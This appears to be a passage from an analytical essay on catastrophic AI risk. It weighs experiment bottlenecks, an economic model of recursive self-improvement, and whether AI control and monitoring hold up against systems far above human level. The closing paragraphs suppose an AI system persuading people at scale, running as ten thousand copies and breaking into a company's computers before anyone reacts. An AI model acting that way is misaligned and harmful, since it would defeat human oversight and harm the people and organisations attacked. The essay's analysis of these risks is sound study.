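Experiments are often the slow part of acquiring knowledge. The AI Futures Project's reply quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Both improved in a similar way, but cars can hurt people, so developers could extend each round of real driving only a little beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit on knowledge that requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy.

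The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in 10 or 20 hours, so the real obstacle is how much data today's AI needs. This is a good point about the number of experiments, but it doesn't address how long each one takes. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. A researcher who needs 30 batches, each based on the results of the last, takes 840 days, while one who learns enough from three takes 84. Making all 30 batches at once takes only 28 days, but then no batch can benefit from the others.

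People don't respond faster just because an AI works faster. An AI persuader can write a thousand times faster than its audience can read, but ten thousand copies of it would still compete for the same limited free time. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get people into 14-minute conversations without paying them. This slowness hinders an attacker who needs people's cooperation, but it helps one who only has to finish before anyone reacts, and attacks carried out entirely on computers involve little waiting.

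### Whether faster AI research feeds itself

The second route could lead to the first if fast, human-level AI researchers built machines that think better than people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that this improvement can run through many AI agents, human researchers and computers, provided each round increases the capacity for the next. It therefore needn't involve a program rewriting its own code.

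Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that this doesn't follow, because good ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. In their basic model, the condition is:

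a + b × c > 1

All three numbers are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

- a is the effect of better algorithms on the pace of further improvements. It is low, or even negative, if the easy ideas have gone.
- b is the effect of better algorithms on how capable AI models are.
- c is the effect of more capable models on the pace of improving algorithms.

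With invented values of 0.3 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 1 for *c*, the total is 0.8. Each 1% improvement in algorithms then raises the pace of further improvement by only 0.8%, so the growth rate falls. If AI became twice as useful in research and *c* rose to 2, the total would be 1.3 and growth would speed up by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate with real data from the Epoch Capabilities Index. They find that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. If these percentages compound, a ten-point gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly 4 times needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

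On this estimate, AI isn't yet contributing enough to AI research for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they see signs that the 9% is rising. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps are also weak evidence for such an important number.

Experiments could be the bottleneck here too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An AI that has ideas a thousand times faster still has to wait for chips to test them. In a report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell adds that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has taken over the research.

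An acceleration could also be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, the total would fall by half and then stop falling. Other improvements also have a maximum. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

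The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues show that the abilities that improve algorithms could accelerate without those that matter in the rest of the economy. Chalmers had a similar worry about programming ability. This case is easy to describe with several scales, because the line rises steeply on one and not on the others.

### Risk without a common scale

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on its power rather than its intelligence. A general of average intelligence can change far more than a brilliant prisoner with no visitors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put much of their hope in control: limiting what systems can do, monitoring them and letting people intervene.

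Power, like intelligence, doesn't fit on a single scale, because it includes money, access to computers, legal authority and people who are willing to help. But looking at power instead of intelligence is still useful, because people can count a machine's copies, bank balances and passwords, and can decide how many of each it gets.

How well control would work depends partly on how far the machine is ahead of humans. The AI Futures Project supports control for systems near the human level but doubts that it would hold far above that level. A good password protects someone from ordinary criminals, the group says, but not from a state intelligence agency that really wants to get in. This argument requires the machine to have a large advantage in getting past defences, but it doesn't require a ranking of overall intelligence.

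Most arguments about catastrophic risk can be restated in this way. Those based on speed and copying need no common scale of intelligence, because hours and numbers of copies already form ratio scales. An argument about one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, needs only a ranking by that skill. Arguments about runaway AI research need a measure of research productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate. Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine also works without a common scale, because a machine can surpass people in every intellectual activity without there being a unit that measures them all.

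The comparison with mice doesn't show that people would be helpless against a superintelligence. It treats the gap between people and a superintelligence as equal to the gap between mice and people, which requires a unit for measuring both. Even with such a unit, the conclusion wouldn't follow for tasks in which chance or missing information keeps everyone's performance similar. Defenders of the argument would have to show, for each task, that better-than-human performance is possible, that a machine could achieve it, and that the advantage would matter in a conflict.

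The lack of a common scale shouldn't reassure us either. Even if Kelly is right to object to the phrase "smarter than humans", a system could still write more persuasively than any canvasser, work overnight as ten thousand copies, and break into a company's computers before anyone there read the first alert.
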